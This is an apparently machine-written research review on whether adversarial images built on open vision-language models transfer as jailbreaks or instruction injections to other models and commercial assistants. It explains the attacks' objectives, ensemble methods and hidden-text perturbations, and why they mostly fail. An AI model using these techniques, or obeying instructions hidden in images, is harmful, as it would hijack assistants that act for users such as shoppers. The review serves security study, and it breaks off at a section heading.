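# Do adversarial images built on open models hijack other vision-language models and commercial assistants?

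## What is an instruction-carrying image, and what counts as transfer?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. The commercial assistants GPT, Claude and Gemini all accept images, and people use them to describe photographs, read documents and, increasingly, to visit and act on websites. Anyone who supplies an image therefore supplies part of the model's input. An instruction-carrying image is one that an attacker has altered, usually with many small pixel changes, so that a VLM follows the attacker's text or goal instead of the user's.

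Attackers normally need the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to find those changes. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but the companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini keep theirs private. An attacker who wants to reach a closed model must therefore build the image on an open one and hope it also works on the closed one. When it does, researchers say the image transfers.

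Suppose a seller lists a kettle on a shopping site, and a customer asks an AI shopping assistant to look at the page and help them choose. The seller controls the product photograph but does not know how the customer will phrase the question, has no access to the assistant's model, and never sees its reply.

### How a vision-language model reads an image

Most open VLMs have three parts connected in sequence. An image encoder cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A 224 by 224 pixel picture with 14 by 14 pixel patches gives 16 rows of 16 patches, and so 256 vectors. A projector, often a very small network, converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the picture and word vectors in one sequence and predicts its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

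*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the open model LLaVA, describes about the simplest version of this. LLaVA's encoder is CLIP, an open network trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. CLIP maps the picture X to features Z, a single matrix W turns Z into H = WZ, and the chat model Vicuna takes H as input alongside the user's words.

This adapter design helps an attacker in two ways. First, every step from pixel to output word is smooth, so an attacker can compute how a small change to any colour value would affect the probability of any given answer. Second, builders reuse parts. For example, LLaVA and Mini GPT-4, both attacked in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023), each join a CLIP-type encoder to Vicuna.

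Early-fusion models instead process image and text tokens in one network trained on both together. According to *MoMa* (2024), the tokenizer in Meta's Chameleon converts a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 discrete tokens, each chosen from a codebook of 8,192 entries. Choosing an entry works like rounding, which blocks the attacker's calculation because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the tokens unchanged but occasionally switches one to a different entry.

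Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, got around this with a small network that acts as a smooth approximation of the tokenizer. Images optimized with one version of this network drew harmful answers from Chameleon on 70.0% of test prompts when the network was in place, but on 0.0% when the real tokenizer was used. With a second version, the rate fell from 71.3% to 47.5%. The language model stayed the same and only the path from the pixels changed, which suggests that an optimized image can depend closely on the exact system used to produce it.

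Terminology in this area is inconsistent. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, reserve "early fusion" for designs that map every kind of input into one shared space without independent encoders, while *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) uses it for models with separate encoders whose outputs meet before the language model. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, use a clearer concept, the "fusion boundary", which is the first layer in which vision and text tokens can interact. LLaVA does a great deal of vision-only processing before that boundary, while some recent models do almost none.

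Adapter models are still the most common. According to Brown and colleagues, most multimodal models use a separately pretrained encoder, though Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, trains its own from scratch alongside the language model, and a few others have dropped the encoder. Outsiders mostly have to guess how commercial models work. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2023 that OpenAI had not disclosed how GPT-4 handles images. Rando and colleagues count Gemini among the early-fusion models.

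### The perturbation and its budget

The perturbation, written δ, is the difference between the altered picture and the original. A perturbation budget, ε, caps the change to any single value. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, state it in the usual form:

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the clean image, x′ the altered one, and ‖δ‖∞ the largest change to any one colour value. Each pixel in a digital image has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. At ε = 16/255, each value can change by at most 16, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 104 to 136. A value of 250 can fall to 234 but rise only to 255.

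A change of 16 steps out of 255 is small for one value, but a 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values. The method is powerful because the attacker can change them all at once, each in whichever direction helps. Papers often call changes of this size imperceptible, but they can be visible in a picture of a smooth grey kettle on a white background.

Not every study sets such a cap. Rando and colleagues let their images become arbitrarily distorted, and Carlini and colleagues allowed a very large budget and reported the total distance each image had moved from the original. A success rate is hard to interpret without the budget, because an attacker with no cap can replace the photograph altogether.

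### Where the idea came from

Instruction-carrying images grew out of an attack on text, which Greshake and colleagues demonstrated in 2023. They showed that instructions hidden in a web page or an email can take over a language model that reads it on a user's behalf. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) extended the attack to images and audio clips in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, using two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. Bailey and colleagues then named such images "image hijacks", according to the short history in *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026).

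The Cornell Tech team ruled out two simpler methods before finding one that worked. Writing the instruction into the picture as ordinary text had no effect on either model. The team also considered matching the encoder's vectors for the picture to the language model's vectors for the written instruction. But the encoder and the language model's word vectors are trained separately, and no picture produces vectors close enough to those of the text. Researchers call this the modality gap. Even a perfect match would have erased the picture's content, so the model could not have talked about it.

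The successful method was a whole-model attack, which treats the complete VLM as one function and searches for the perturbation that makes the attacker's text likely:

minimize over δ: L( θ(q, x + δ), y* )

In this formula, θ is the model, q is the user's question, y* is the attacker's text, and L is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives y* a higher probability. The attacker cannot know q in advance, so they optimize the image over plausible questions, such as a request to describe it.

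Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this in two ways. In a targeted-output attack, y* is the message the user will read, and in one example PandaGPT produced a phishing message. In dialog poisoning, y* is a reply stating that the chatbot will follow some instruction from now on. Chatbots process the whole conversation at every turn, so this reply also affects later answers. In one example LLaVA then talked like a pirate, and in another it kept mentioning cows while still answering correctly about the picture.

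The paper presents these attacks as proofs of concept. It gives worked examples instead of success rates and sets no bound on the perturbation, and the chatbot's first reply includes the telltale declaration, which the user can read. The attacker also had the weights of the target model, an assumption the paper defends on the grounds that some models are released openly and others could leak. The images were not tested on any other model.

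### Injection, jailbreaks and plain writing

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. A malicious user tries to make the model produce something its developer forbids, such as instructions for a bomb, which is called a jailbreak. A malicious third party, like the kettle seller, plants content that an honest user's model will later read, which is called instruction injection. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also separates the two in its taxonomy of attacks, listing jailbreaking under direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection as its own class. People still confuse the terms, and the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained in a blog post that he kept seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking.

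Confusing jailbreaks with injections distorts the evidence about transfer, because a jailbreak rate is a poor estimate of an injection rate and could be too high or too low. It could be too high because a jailbreak succeeds if the model complies in any words, and the picture can look like static, since the attacker is the one uploading it. The seller needs particular content from a picture that looks like a kettle. The jailbreak rate could also be too low, because the seller's text may look innocent, and a model trained to refuse bomb recipes has no comparable training against praising kettles.

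Readable text printed on an image is also a separate case from transfer. The seller could print "recommend this kettle" across the photograph without any model weights, optimization or surrogate model (the open model on which an attacker builds the image). This failed on LLaVA and PandaGPT in 2023, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues expected that it might work on models trained to read text in pictures, as current commercial models are. If an assistant obeys the printed words, the fault is that it follows instructions written in pictures, and no attack has transferred from another model.

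Ding and colleagues describe a trade-off between visible words, which give fine control over the output but are easy to notice, and faint perturbations, which are well hidden but control the output only loosely. Their own method combines the two by printing the attacker's words very faintly, within the perturbation budget, and adding an optimized perturbation on top. Common defences such as instruction detectors and perplexity filters (which flag improbable strings of text) check the written prompt and not the pixels, as *Walking the Embedding Space* points out, so they don't examine either kind of image.

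### Three levels of success

Published studies use "work" to describe at least three different outcomes for an image like the seller's photograph, and some are much harder to achieve than others.

The mildest effect is a changed description. The customer asks what the photograph shows, and the assistant answers that it is a polished copper kettle. The exact wording doesn't matter as long as the answer conveys that the kettle is copper. An attacker can use an encoder attack for this, which changes the photograph so that its vectors move towards those of a real picture of a copper kettle, without using the language model.

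Making the assistant write a chosen sentence, such as "This is the safest kettle on the site, order it today," is harder. The attacker has to control a sequence of tokens, and a sentence with a similar meaning may be useless if it was supposed to contain a particular web address. Ding and colleagues explain why matching encoder features works poorly here. Matching the features of another natural picture carries over that picture's general meaning, and no ordinary photograph means "order it today". Matching the features of the sentence itself runs into the modality gap again.

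An executed action requires the assistant to do more than produce text, such as putting the kettle in the basket and paying for it. The model has to issue the right command to its tools, at the right step and in the right format, and the software around it has to let the command through. A confirmation screen would stop the purchase even if the image had made the model issue the correct command.

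The levels do not always build on one another. If the customer had asked for a copper kettle, a changed description could be enough to trigger the purchase. The assistant would then be acting on the customer's request and false information, without having received any instruction from the seller. When a paper reports that an image made an agent act, one has to check whether the image conveyed an instruction or only changed the description.

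Published definitions often blur these distinctions. Ding and colleagues, for instance, formally count an attack as successful when the output "semantically contains, implies, or operationally executes" what the attacker wanted. By this definition, a paraphrase in a chat window and a completed purchase are both successes. An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials that meet a paper's own definition of success, so it means little without that definition.

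### Why transfer decides the risk, and why people expected it

Optimizing these images requires the model's weights, which the seller lacks. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a workaround for image classifiers, in which the attacker runs the attack on a local or public model and then sends the finished picture to the remote service. In the strict "one-shot" version, the attacker, like the seller, gets no feedback and cannot adjust the picture afterwards. If such pictures transfer, one photograph could affect every customer whose assistant opens the page. Otherwise, the results on LLaVA mostly concern people who run open models.

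In 2023 there were good reasons to expect transfer. The oldest came from work on image classifiers, networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) altered 100 pictures to fool one of five classifiers, then showed them to the other four. The attack transferred easily when any wrong label counted, with the other classifiers labeling only 5% to 39% of the pictures correctly. But when the attacker wanted one particular wrong label, at most 4% of the pictures produced it on a second classifier.

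The result changed when the team attacked an ensemble of four surrogates at once. The fifth classifier then gave the attacker's chosen label for 11% to 46% of pictures, depending on which classifier was held out. The team reasoned that a picture that fools several models probably exploits something they share. Plots of the classifiers' decisions fitted this explanation. The regions where each model gave the chosen label lined up well across the four surrogates, and the held-out model also had such a region, though a much smaller one.

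The team also sent its pictures to Clarifai, a commercial service, without knowing anything about its model or training data. The team subjectively judged that 18% of the ensemble pictures received a label close to the target, compared with 2% of those built on a single model. These perturbations were large by later standards. The ensemble pictures with chosen labels differed from the originals by about 30 steps per colour value (as a root mean square), while a budget of 16/255 allows at most 16.

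In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues tested transfer with text in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They optimized strings of odd-looking tokens on the open language models Vicuna and Guanaco, then appended them to harmful requests sent to closed models. The table gives the share of 388 requests that succeeded.

| Closed model | Request alone | One suffix, built on Vicuna and Guanaco | Best of several suffixes |
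|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Images seemed even better suited to these attacks than text. Text tokens are discrete, so an attacker has to search among substitutions, whereas pixel values vary almost continuously and can be optimized by following the gradient. Carlini and colleagues had just found that the text attacks then available mostly failed against Vicuna in a chat setting, while images made open VLMs produce the chosen toxic text in 100% of trials. If text attacks transferred to GPT-4 despite being harder to optimize, image attacks could be expected to transfer too. Shared encoders were another reason to expect transfer, and *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) reported successful attacks on several VLMs using access to the vision encoder alone.

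The same evidence also gave reasons to doubt that instruction-carrying images would transfer. Zou and colleagues suspected that their suffixes worked so well on GPT models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs, so the result may partly have reflected similarity between the models. The Claude 2 figures were consistent with that suspicion. They were also measuring jailbreaks, where any compliant answer counts as a success. In the classifier results, a chosen label had transferred far less readily than an arbitrary error, even with only 1,000 possible labels, and the number of possible sentences is far larger. By October 2024, Rando and colleagues had reported that their jailbreak images for Chameleon did not transfer to other models, in line with a large study of adapter-based VLMs by Schaeffer and colleagues.

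## Do images optimized on whole open models hijack other open models?

Early tests gave conflicting answers, partly because the teams measured different things. In *Image Hijacks* (2023), Bailey, Ong and colleagues ran a whole-model attack on LLaVA to make it answer any request with a chosen sentence inviting the user to download a guide from malware.com. They counted a success only when the output matched that sentence exactly. With a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 99% of test instructions, none of which the team had used to build the image. At 2/255 it never succeeded.

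So the image worked for questions the attacker had never seen, as the kettle seller's image would have to, but it didn't work on other models. An image built on LLaVA never produced the sentence on BLIP-2, another open VLM, and one built on BLIP-2 never produced it on LLaVA. The team then optimized one image on both LLaVA and a third model, InstructBLIP, by adding their losses. This image succeeded in 99.8% of trials on LLaVA, 80.6% on InstructBLIP and 0% on BLIP-2.

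The image did lower the loss on BLIP-2, from about 5 to between 3 and 4, and the team suggested that a larger ensemble might succeed. But even a loss of 3 is far from success. If the loss is an average per token, as is usual, BLIP-2 gave each correct token a probability of about 5%, so the chance of a dozen correct tokens in a row would be far below one in a trillion.

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, had a looser goal and got a result that looked better for the attacker. They searched for an image that makes hateful text likely in general:

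minimize over x: − Σᵢ log p( yᵢ | x )

Here x is the image, the yᵢ are 66 derogatory sentences, and p is the probability the model assigns to each sentence given only the image. On MiniGPT-4, the optimized image also made the model obey harmful requests mostly unrelated to those sentences, such as for help with violent crime.

To test transfer, the team gave three models 1,225 text openings known to provoke toxic continuations. The table shows the percentage of continuations that an automatic scorer rated toxic in at least one of six ways.

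| Image built on | Tested on MiniGPT-4 | Tested on InstructBLIP | Tested on LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 17.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4 | 61.3 | 20.6 |
| LLaVA | 44.8 | 46.5 | 52.3 |

Every transferred image raised toxicity, by 8.7 to 23.3 percentage points. The two largest increases were between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which share a language model (Vicuna) and a type of image encoder. But each figure is the best of four images with different perturbation budgets, and an attacker who gets no feedback couldn't pick the best one. Getting a model to continue a nasty passage in the same tone is also much easier than getting it to answer a request it would normally refuse.

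Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, applied that higher standard to both methods. They built the images on MiniGPT-4, paired them with 1,445 harmful questions, and used the Llama Guard classifier to label each answer harmful or not. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

| Model tested | No attack | Qi and colleagues' method | Bailey and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
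| MiniGPT-4 (surrogate) | 9.68 | 34.08 | 36.74 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 17.93 | 15.75 | 17.11 |
| Fuyu | 8.66 | 6.75 | 6.27 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.39 | 2.45 | 2.86 |
| CogVLM | 6.95 | 9.68 | 8.38 |
| GPT-4V | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both methods more than tripled the rate of harmful answers on the surrogate model. No other model's rate rose by as much as three percentage points, and the rates for LLaVA and Fuyu fell slightly.

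A more recent re-test seems to confirm this, although part of its evidence is weaker than it looks. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, rebuilt Qi and colleagues' attack on a newer model, Qwen2-VL, and tried it on five others. Those models complied with 5.61% of harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, compared with 5.96% without an attack. But the image had also failed on Qwen2-VL itself, where the rate was 0.38% with or without it, so there was no working attack to transfer. A fairer test in the same paper used UMK, a method that optimizes an image and a text string together. UMK reached 70% compliance on Qwen2-VL and averaged 5.19% on the other five models.

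### A search across more than 40 models

These experiments used only a few models, which differed in many ways at once, so when an image failed, nobody could tell whether the encoder, the language model or the training was responsible. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tried to separate these factors in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), which appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. Two of the researchers, Luke Bailey and Scott Emmons, had also worked on *Image Hijacks*.

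The attack is the standard whole-model one, extended to many prompts and many models:

L(image) = − Σₙ Σ_VLM log p_VLM( responseₙ | promptₙ, image )

For each harmful prompt n, the attacker has written the response they want. The formula adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that each attacked VLM gives to that response, over all prompts and models. The logarithm penalizes an image heavily for failing on any one model. If two models each give a response a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 1.4. If one gives it 0.99 and the other 0.01, the loss is about 4.6, so the search favours images that work on every model in the ensemble.

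The team attacked and tested more than 40 open VLMs. Most came from Prismatic, a family whose developers had systematically varied the parts and the training. The team added 18 models of its own by pairing each of six newer language models with three choices of image encoder. Many pairs in the collection shared an encoder but not a language model, or the reverse. Only some of the language models had gone through safety training.

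The targets came from three sets of prompts and responses. In the first, AdvBench, every target response begins with "Sure" and then restates the request. The second was a hand-edited selection from Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke a model into harmful answers. For the third, the team had Claude 3 Opus write prompts on 51 harmful topics and Llama 3 write the answers. The third set had 48,000 training pairs, while the other two had 416 each.

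The study measured success in two ways, both on prompts that the team had held back from the optimization. The first was the loss, which takes little computation but misses responses that are as harmful as the target and worded differently. The second was a rating by Claude 3 Opus, which read the model's output and scored it from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions). The team rescaled these ratings to 0–100%, so the percentages are average ratings, not the share of attacks that succeeded. The team also tried two specialized classifiers, one of them a later version of Llama Guard, but dropped both because they often disagreed with the researchers' judgment.

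### Unrelated models

The team first built images on each of 30 models separately. The attack worked on every model, and about as quickly on the safety-trained ones as on the rest. None of the images transferred to any other model, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. This was true whether the search started from random noise or a photograph, and whichever set of prompts supplied the targets.

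The finding about encoders fits the earlier failure on BLIP-2. According to Schaeffer and colleagues' survey of open models, BLIP-2 uses one of two image encoders. Bailey and colleagues' ensemble combined LLaVA, which has one of them, and InstructBLIP, which has the other, so it included the encoder of whichever BLIP-2 version they tested.

The team next tried ensembles, which had helped attacks transfer between image classifiers in 2016. They formed three ensembles of eight VLMs and optimized one image on each ensemble. Every image jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble and none outside it, even when the team kept optimizing long after the attack had succeeded. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one and ended at the same loss, which suggests that requiring an image to work on eight models does little to narrow down the possible images.

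The difficulty of transferring jailbreaks between these models seems to be specific to images. In a follow-up, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, some of the same researchers (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) optimized strings of text on pairs of Prismatic models and tried them, with no image, on 14 others. Results varied widely, but some strings succeeded on up to 100% of requests to models they were not built on.

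Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute a 2024 report by Niu and colleagues that images built on three versions of MiniGPT-4 jailbroke several other open models. They object that Niu and colleagues counted any output without a stock refusal phrase as a success, including nonsense, and gave no success rates for ordinary images. The reported rate for LLaVA, about 25%, was roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues had measured without any attack. LLaVA also gave a nearly identical answer to the paper's showcase example, a request for a fake news story about a politician, when they sent it with no image.

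### Closely related models

The team found no transfer between different models, so they tested models that were almost the same. Four Prismatic models started from the same encoder, the same language model and the same random values in the projector. One was trained on LLaVA's instruction data, and the others were trained on that data plus one or two further datasets. An image built on the first model partly worked on the other three. On a five-point scale, Claude's score for their answers rose from about 1.6 to between 2.6 and 3.4, compared with about 4.5 on the attacked model.

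Further training weakens the effect. The researchers built an image on a model that had gone through its training data once, then tested it on later checkpoints (saved copies) of the same model. The image worked best on copies trained for another quarter or half of a pass, and less well after two passes. After three, the success rate was about 40%, compared with about 30% with no attack. The researchers note that success rates can vary by around ten points through random sampling alone, so by then the image may have had almost no effect.

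In one case, an image built on a model trained in one stage had no effect on a model that had started out identical but was trained in two. Developers often train VLMs in two stages, adjusting only the projector at first and then the projector and language model together, but Prismatic's developers had found that skipping the first stage works equally well. The first stage leaves the language model untouched, so its main effect is to give the projector different values before joint training begins. The team took this failure as a strong hint that how image vectors enter the language model matters a great deal for transfer.

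In the last experiment, the team used nine models that each differed from a common starting point in one respect, such as extra data or longer training. It chose one as the target and optimized an image on one, two or all eight of the others. Transfer improved with each increase, and with all eight the target's score came close to the maximum. The two-stage model was again the exception, resisting even images optimized on all eight others.

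This is the study's only strong transfer to a model outside the attacked set, and it required surrogates that an attacker would rarely have. For example, when the target was the copy saved after one and a half passes, the eight surrogates included copies of the same model from both earlier and later in its training. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has such copies of GPT, Claude or Gemini. A company that lightly retrains a public model and sells the result as an assistant would probably be more vulnerable, because attackers can download the original and make their own variants, though the study didn't test any such product. The researchers say they cannot define "highly similar" mathematically, so for now the only way to find out whether two models are similar enough is to try an image on both.

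### What the jailbreak results imply for injection

Schaeffer and colleagues tested only jailbreaks, so their transfer rates could underestimate or overestimate the kettle seller's chances. The rates could be too low if refusals stopped the images. Chen and colleagues gave refusals as the main reason their images failed on GPT-4V, which could detect that the questions were harmful. But refusals can't explain much of the failure on the open models, because the images also failed to transfer to the ones without safety training.

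The rates are more likely to be too high. Schaeffer and colleagues counted harmful help in any wording as a success, and they state no limit on how much their images could differ from the original. If even those images can't make other models give harmful help, a faint perturbation seems unlikely to make them produce an exact sentence.

The few direct tests of injection support the more pessimistic view of the attacker's chances. The malware.com sentence in Bailey and colleagues' experiments was an injection, and its transfer rate was zero. In their informal tests, images meant to spread a false claim, such as that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome, also didn't transfer to other models.

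In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on agents that operate a computer from screenshots. They altered a patch of the desktop background to make the agent's VLM write out a short malicious program, and again counted only exact matches as successes. One patch, optimized on three models from Meta's Llama 3.2 family, worked at least nine times in ten on all three, even with tasks and screen layouts not used in the optimization. It failed on a fourth model from the same family, where it made the malicious text only slightly more likely.

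The fourth model was closely related to the other three. It was the large version of Llama 3.2 before instruction training, and the ensemble included the large version after that training and the small version before it. Models can therefore share a developer and a name without being similar enough for an image to transfer. The evidence on injection is still limited because each paper held out only one or two models, and neither ran tests on the scale of the jailbreak study.

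### Why a failed search is not a proof

Schaeffer and colleagues write, "we do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist". They say that limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks, and that optimizing the images differently might have changed the findings significantly.

This caution is justified, because a search gives evidence only about the images it reached. A proof of robustness would have to cover every image within some perturbation budget, including those that no known method would find. Researchers can prove this for some image classifiers, using methods called certified defences. Bailey and colleagues trace the popularity of these methods to a 2018 paper in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that many defences had looked secure only because they disrupted the gradients that attackers follow. New attacks exploited the remaining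 weaknesses under the same rules the defenders had set for their own tests. The open VLMs in these studies have no defence, certified or otherwise, and Schaeffer and colleagues jailbroke every model they attacked directly.

The ensemble results suggest that transferable images exist. Every time Schaeffer and colleagues attacked eight models together, they found an image that worked on all eight. So if an attacker has only seven of those models, some image that works on the seven also works on the eighth. But many other images work only on the seven, and the attacker can't tell which is which without the eighth model's weights. A better rule for choosing among the candidates could solve this problem.

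The negative result is still good evidence that the standard whole-model attack, used as published, doesn't carry over to an unrelated model. It covers dozens of models, three sets of targets and several kinds of ensemble, and a faulty implementation can't explain it, because the same attack never failed on the models it was built on. It is much weaker evidence about attacks with a different objective. Cui and colleagues have since reported transfer from a single surrogate after changing the loss and restricting the kinds of image the search could produce. They also reworded the requests, and on four other open models the new wording alone drew harmful answers to about a quarter of the AdvBench requests. Adding the image raised that to about 58%.

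## Why do these images fail on other models, and can that be fixed?

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for these failures. The first is that each VLM turns pictures into vectors in its own way, so an image that exploits one model's vectors has no particular effect on another's. The second is that the attack overfits, meaning it settles on an image that depends on accidental details of the surrogate even though images that would work on more models exist. The kettle seller needs surrogates that closely resemble the target if the first explanation is right, but a better search on the same surrogates might be enough if the second is.

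### Shared inputs and private representations

Altered pictures transfer between image classifiers, and text jailbreaks transfer between language models, so it is odd that image jailbreaks do not transfer between VLMs. Gupta and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of attack. A data-space attack changes the input that every model receives, such as the words of a prompt. A representation-space attack changes the vectors that one particular model has computed from its input. Models trained on similar data tend to give similar answers to the same input, but they may compute different vectors in the process. Data-space attacks should therefore transfer, while representation-space attacks should transfer only if the models' vectors happen to be aligned.

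The team proves this for a very simple case. Take a network that reads an input x and outputs a single number:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the network's representation of x, a vector of H numbers, and w holds the weight the network gives to each of them. Now use any invertible matrix Q to build a second network, with representation φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights w̃ = Qᵀw. Its output is always the same as the first network's, because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel:

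w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

Any change to x therefore affects both networks identically, and every data-space attack transfers perfectly.

Suppose instead that the attacker adds a vector δ directly to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · δ, and the second's by w̃ · δ = w · Qδ. These changes match for every δ only if wᵀQ = wᵀ, which does not hold for an arbitrary Q.

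To find out how much of the attack survives, the team lets Q be a random rotation or reflection. The most damaging δ of length ε points in the same direction as w, so δ = εw/‖w‖. It changes the first network's output by ε‖w‖ and the second's by ε(w · Qw)/‖w‖. Dividing the second change by the first gives the transfer ratio:

R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

θ is the angle between w and Qw. At 0° the attack keeps its full force, at 60° it keeps half, and at 90° it does nothing. Beyond 90° it pushes the second network's output the wrong way.

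With only two or three dimensions, a random rotation would often leave much of the attack intact. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. R has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/H, and its average size is roughly √(2/πH). The 7- and 8-billion-parameter language models in the team's later tests use vectors of 4,096 numbers. At that size the average |R| is about 0.0125, so the attack typically keeps little more than 1% of its force, and half the time it pushes in the wrong direction. The team also gives an upper limit on the chance of a larger value:

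P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

For t = 0.1 and H = 4,096, the exponent is −20.475, so the chance of keeping a tenth or more of the force in either direction is below about 3 in a billion.

The second network is no more robust than the first. An attacker who knew Q could rotate δ to match and do just as much damage, so the network is protected only because the attacker doesn't know Q.

### Tests on real networks

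The team first tested the idea on image classifiers. They trained ten networks with the same design and data but different random starting values, then attacked some of them by looking for a single perturbation that would make them classify pictures of one class as another. Perturbing the pixels worked about as well on the other networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Perturbing the vectors at an inner layer worked on the attacked networks but almost never on the others. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks' vectors have not yet diverged much there.

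For language models, the team used soft prompts, which are vectors that an attacker places before a request and that don't correspond to words. They optimized 80 such vectors to make a model comply with harmful requests, then tried them on other models that use vectors of the same length. Across eight models in three size groups, the soft prompts had almost no effect on any model except the one they were built on.

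Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. The team fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave 13 related models. Many soft prompts built on one of these worked equally well on the others. The team also gave pairs of models the same 100 texts and computed the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity was above 0.9 for every pair of these fine-tuned models and below 0.05 for independently developed models.

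A second measure, CKA, also exceeded 0.99 for the relatives, but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent models. CKA compares how each model arranges the texts relative to one another, so rotating all of a model's vectors doesn't change the score. A pair with a CKA near 0.99 and a cosine near zero closely resembles the toy example, because the two models arrange the texts in much the same way but their vectors point in different directions.

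The team's text-only attacks on 16 Prismatic VLMs, described earlier, tended to transfer best to VLMs with a language model from the same family. The choice of image encoder made little difference.

The team compared VLMs' vectors for 100 photographs at three points: after the encoder, after the projector, and at the end of the language model. After the projector, no two VLMs had similar vectors by one measure, but by another, CKA, some groups still did. By the last layer, VLMs built on the same language model had very similar vectors again. The team then skipped the encoder and projector and optimized a perturbation to the vectors that enter the language model. This attack transferred to other VLMs.

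That result suggests that image attacks lose their effect at the projector. It also fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that an image failed on a near-identical model whose projector had gone through an extra training stage. But VLMs built on the same language model are fine-tuned relatives, and the soft-prompt tests had already shown that attacks on vectors transfer between such models. The kettle seller can't supply vectors directly anyway, because a photograph has to go through the target's own encoder and projector.

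### Pixels are a shared input too

The toy example alone does not predict that image jailbreaks will fail on other models. Every VLM that processes the seller's page receives the same pixels, so by the paper's own definitions a changed photograph is a data-space attack and should transfer between models that compute similar outputs. Gupta and colleagues address this by suggesting that, from a VLM's "perspective", text is the data and a picture is more like a disturbance to the model's activations, comparable to a brain implant.

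The analogy has some basis in adapter models, whose language model learned from text before anyone attached an image encoder. But the toy example adds the surrogate's vectors to the target's, whereas in a real attack the target computes its own vectors from the altered pixels. In the classifier tests, pixel changes transferred between networks whose inner layers did not line up, so mismatched vectors don't necessarily stop a pixel attack. The failure to transfer must therefore come from some other difference between VLMs and classifiers, or between the standard jailbreak and the standard classifier attack.

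The team acknowledges that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation, which could affect the prediction in either direction. Two real VLMs do not compute exactly the same function, so even data-space attacks should be somewhat less effective. But shared parts and similar training data could bring the models' vectors closer together than chance would.

Rando and colleagues' jailbreak images for Chameleon, an early-fusion model without a projector, also did not transfer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that early-fusion models also have dissimilar vectors for images, but they tested only adapter models.

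Attacks on image encoders, by contrast, do transfer to other VLMs. *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to VLMs often sharing a standard encoder. On a simple reading of the theory, these attacks should be the least likely to transfer, because they aim directly at vectors inside a model. Gupta and colleagues claim only that unaligned representations block transfer, so they can reply that the encoders' vectors are similar enough. But then predicting transfer requires measuring the alignment of each pair of models, and Gupta's team describes its own similarity measures as heuristic.

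Text attacks also depend on internal similarity. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open language models and compared all 380 ordered pairs. It measured similarity by how often two models placed the same harmless prompts close together. Pairs with very similar representations never showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. So text and image attacks may differ by degree in how much similarity they need.

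Gupta and colleagues also list ways successful image attacks differ from the jailbreaks they are trying to explain. Some put meaningful content in the picture, some provoke generally toxic text instead of making the model follow harmful instructions, and some aim for one specific result instead of working on any request. They say it is unclear which difference matters most. All of them concern what the attacker wants the image to do, which a theory about the models' representations does not directly address.

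### Overfitting to the surrogate

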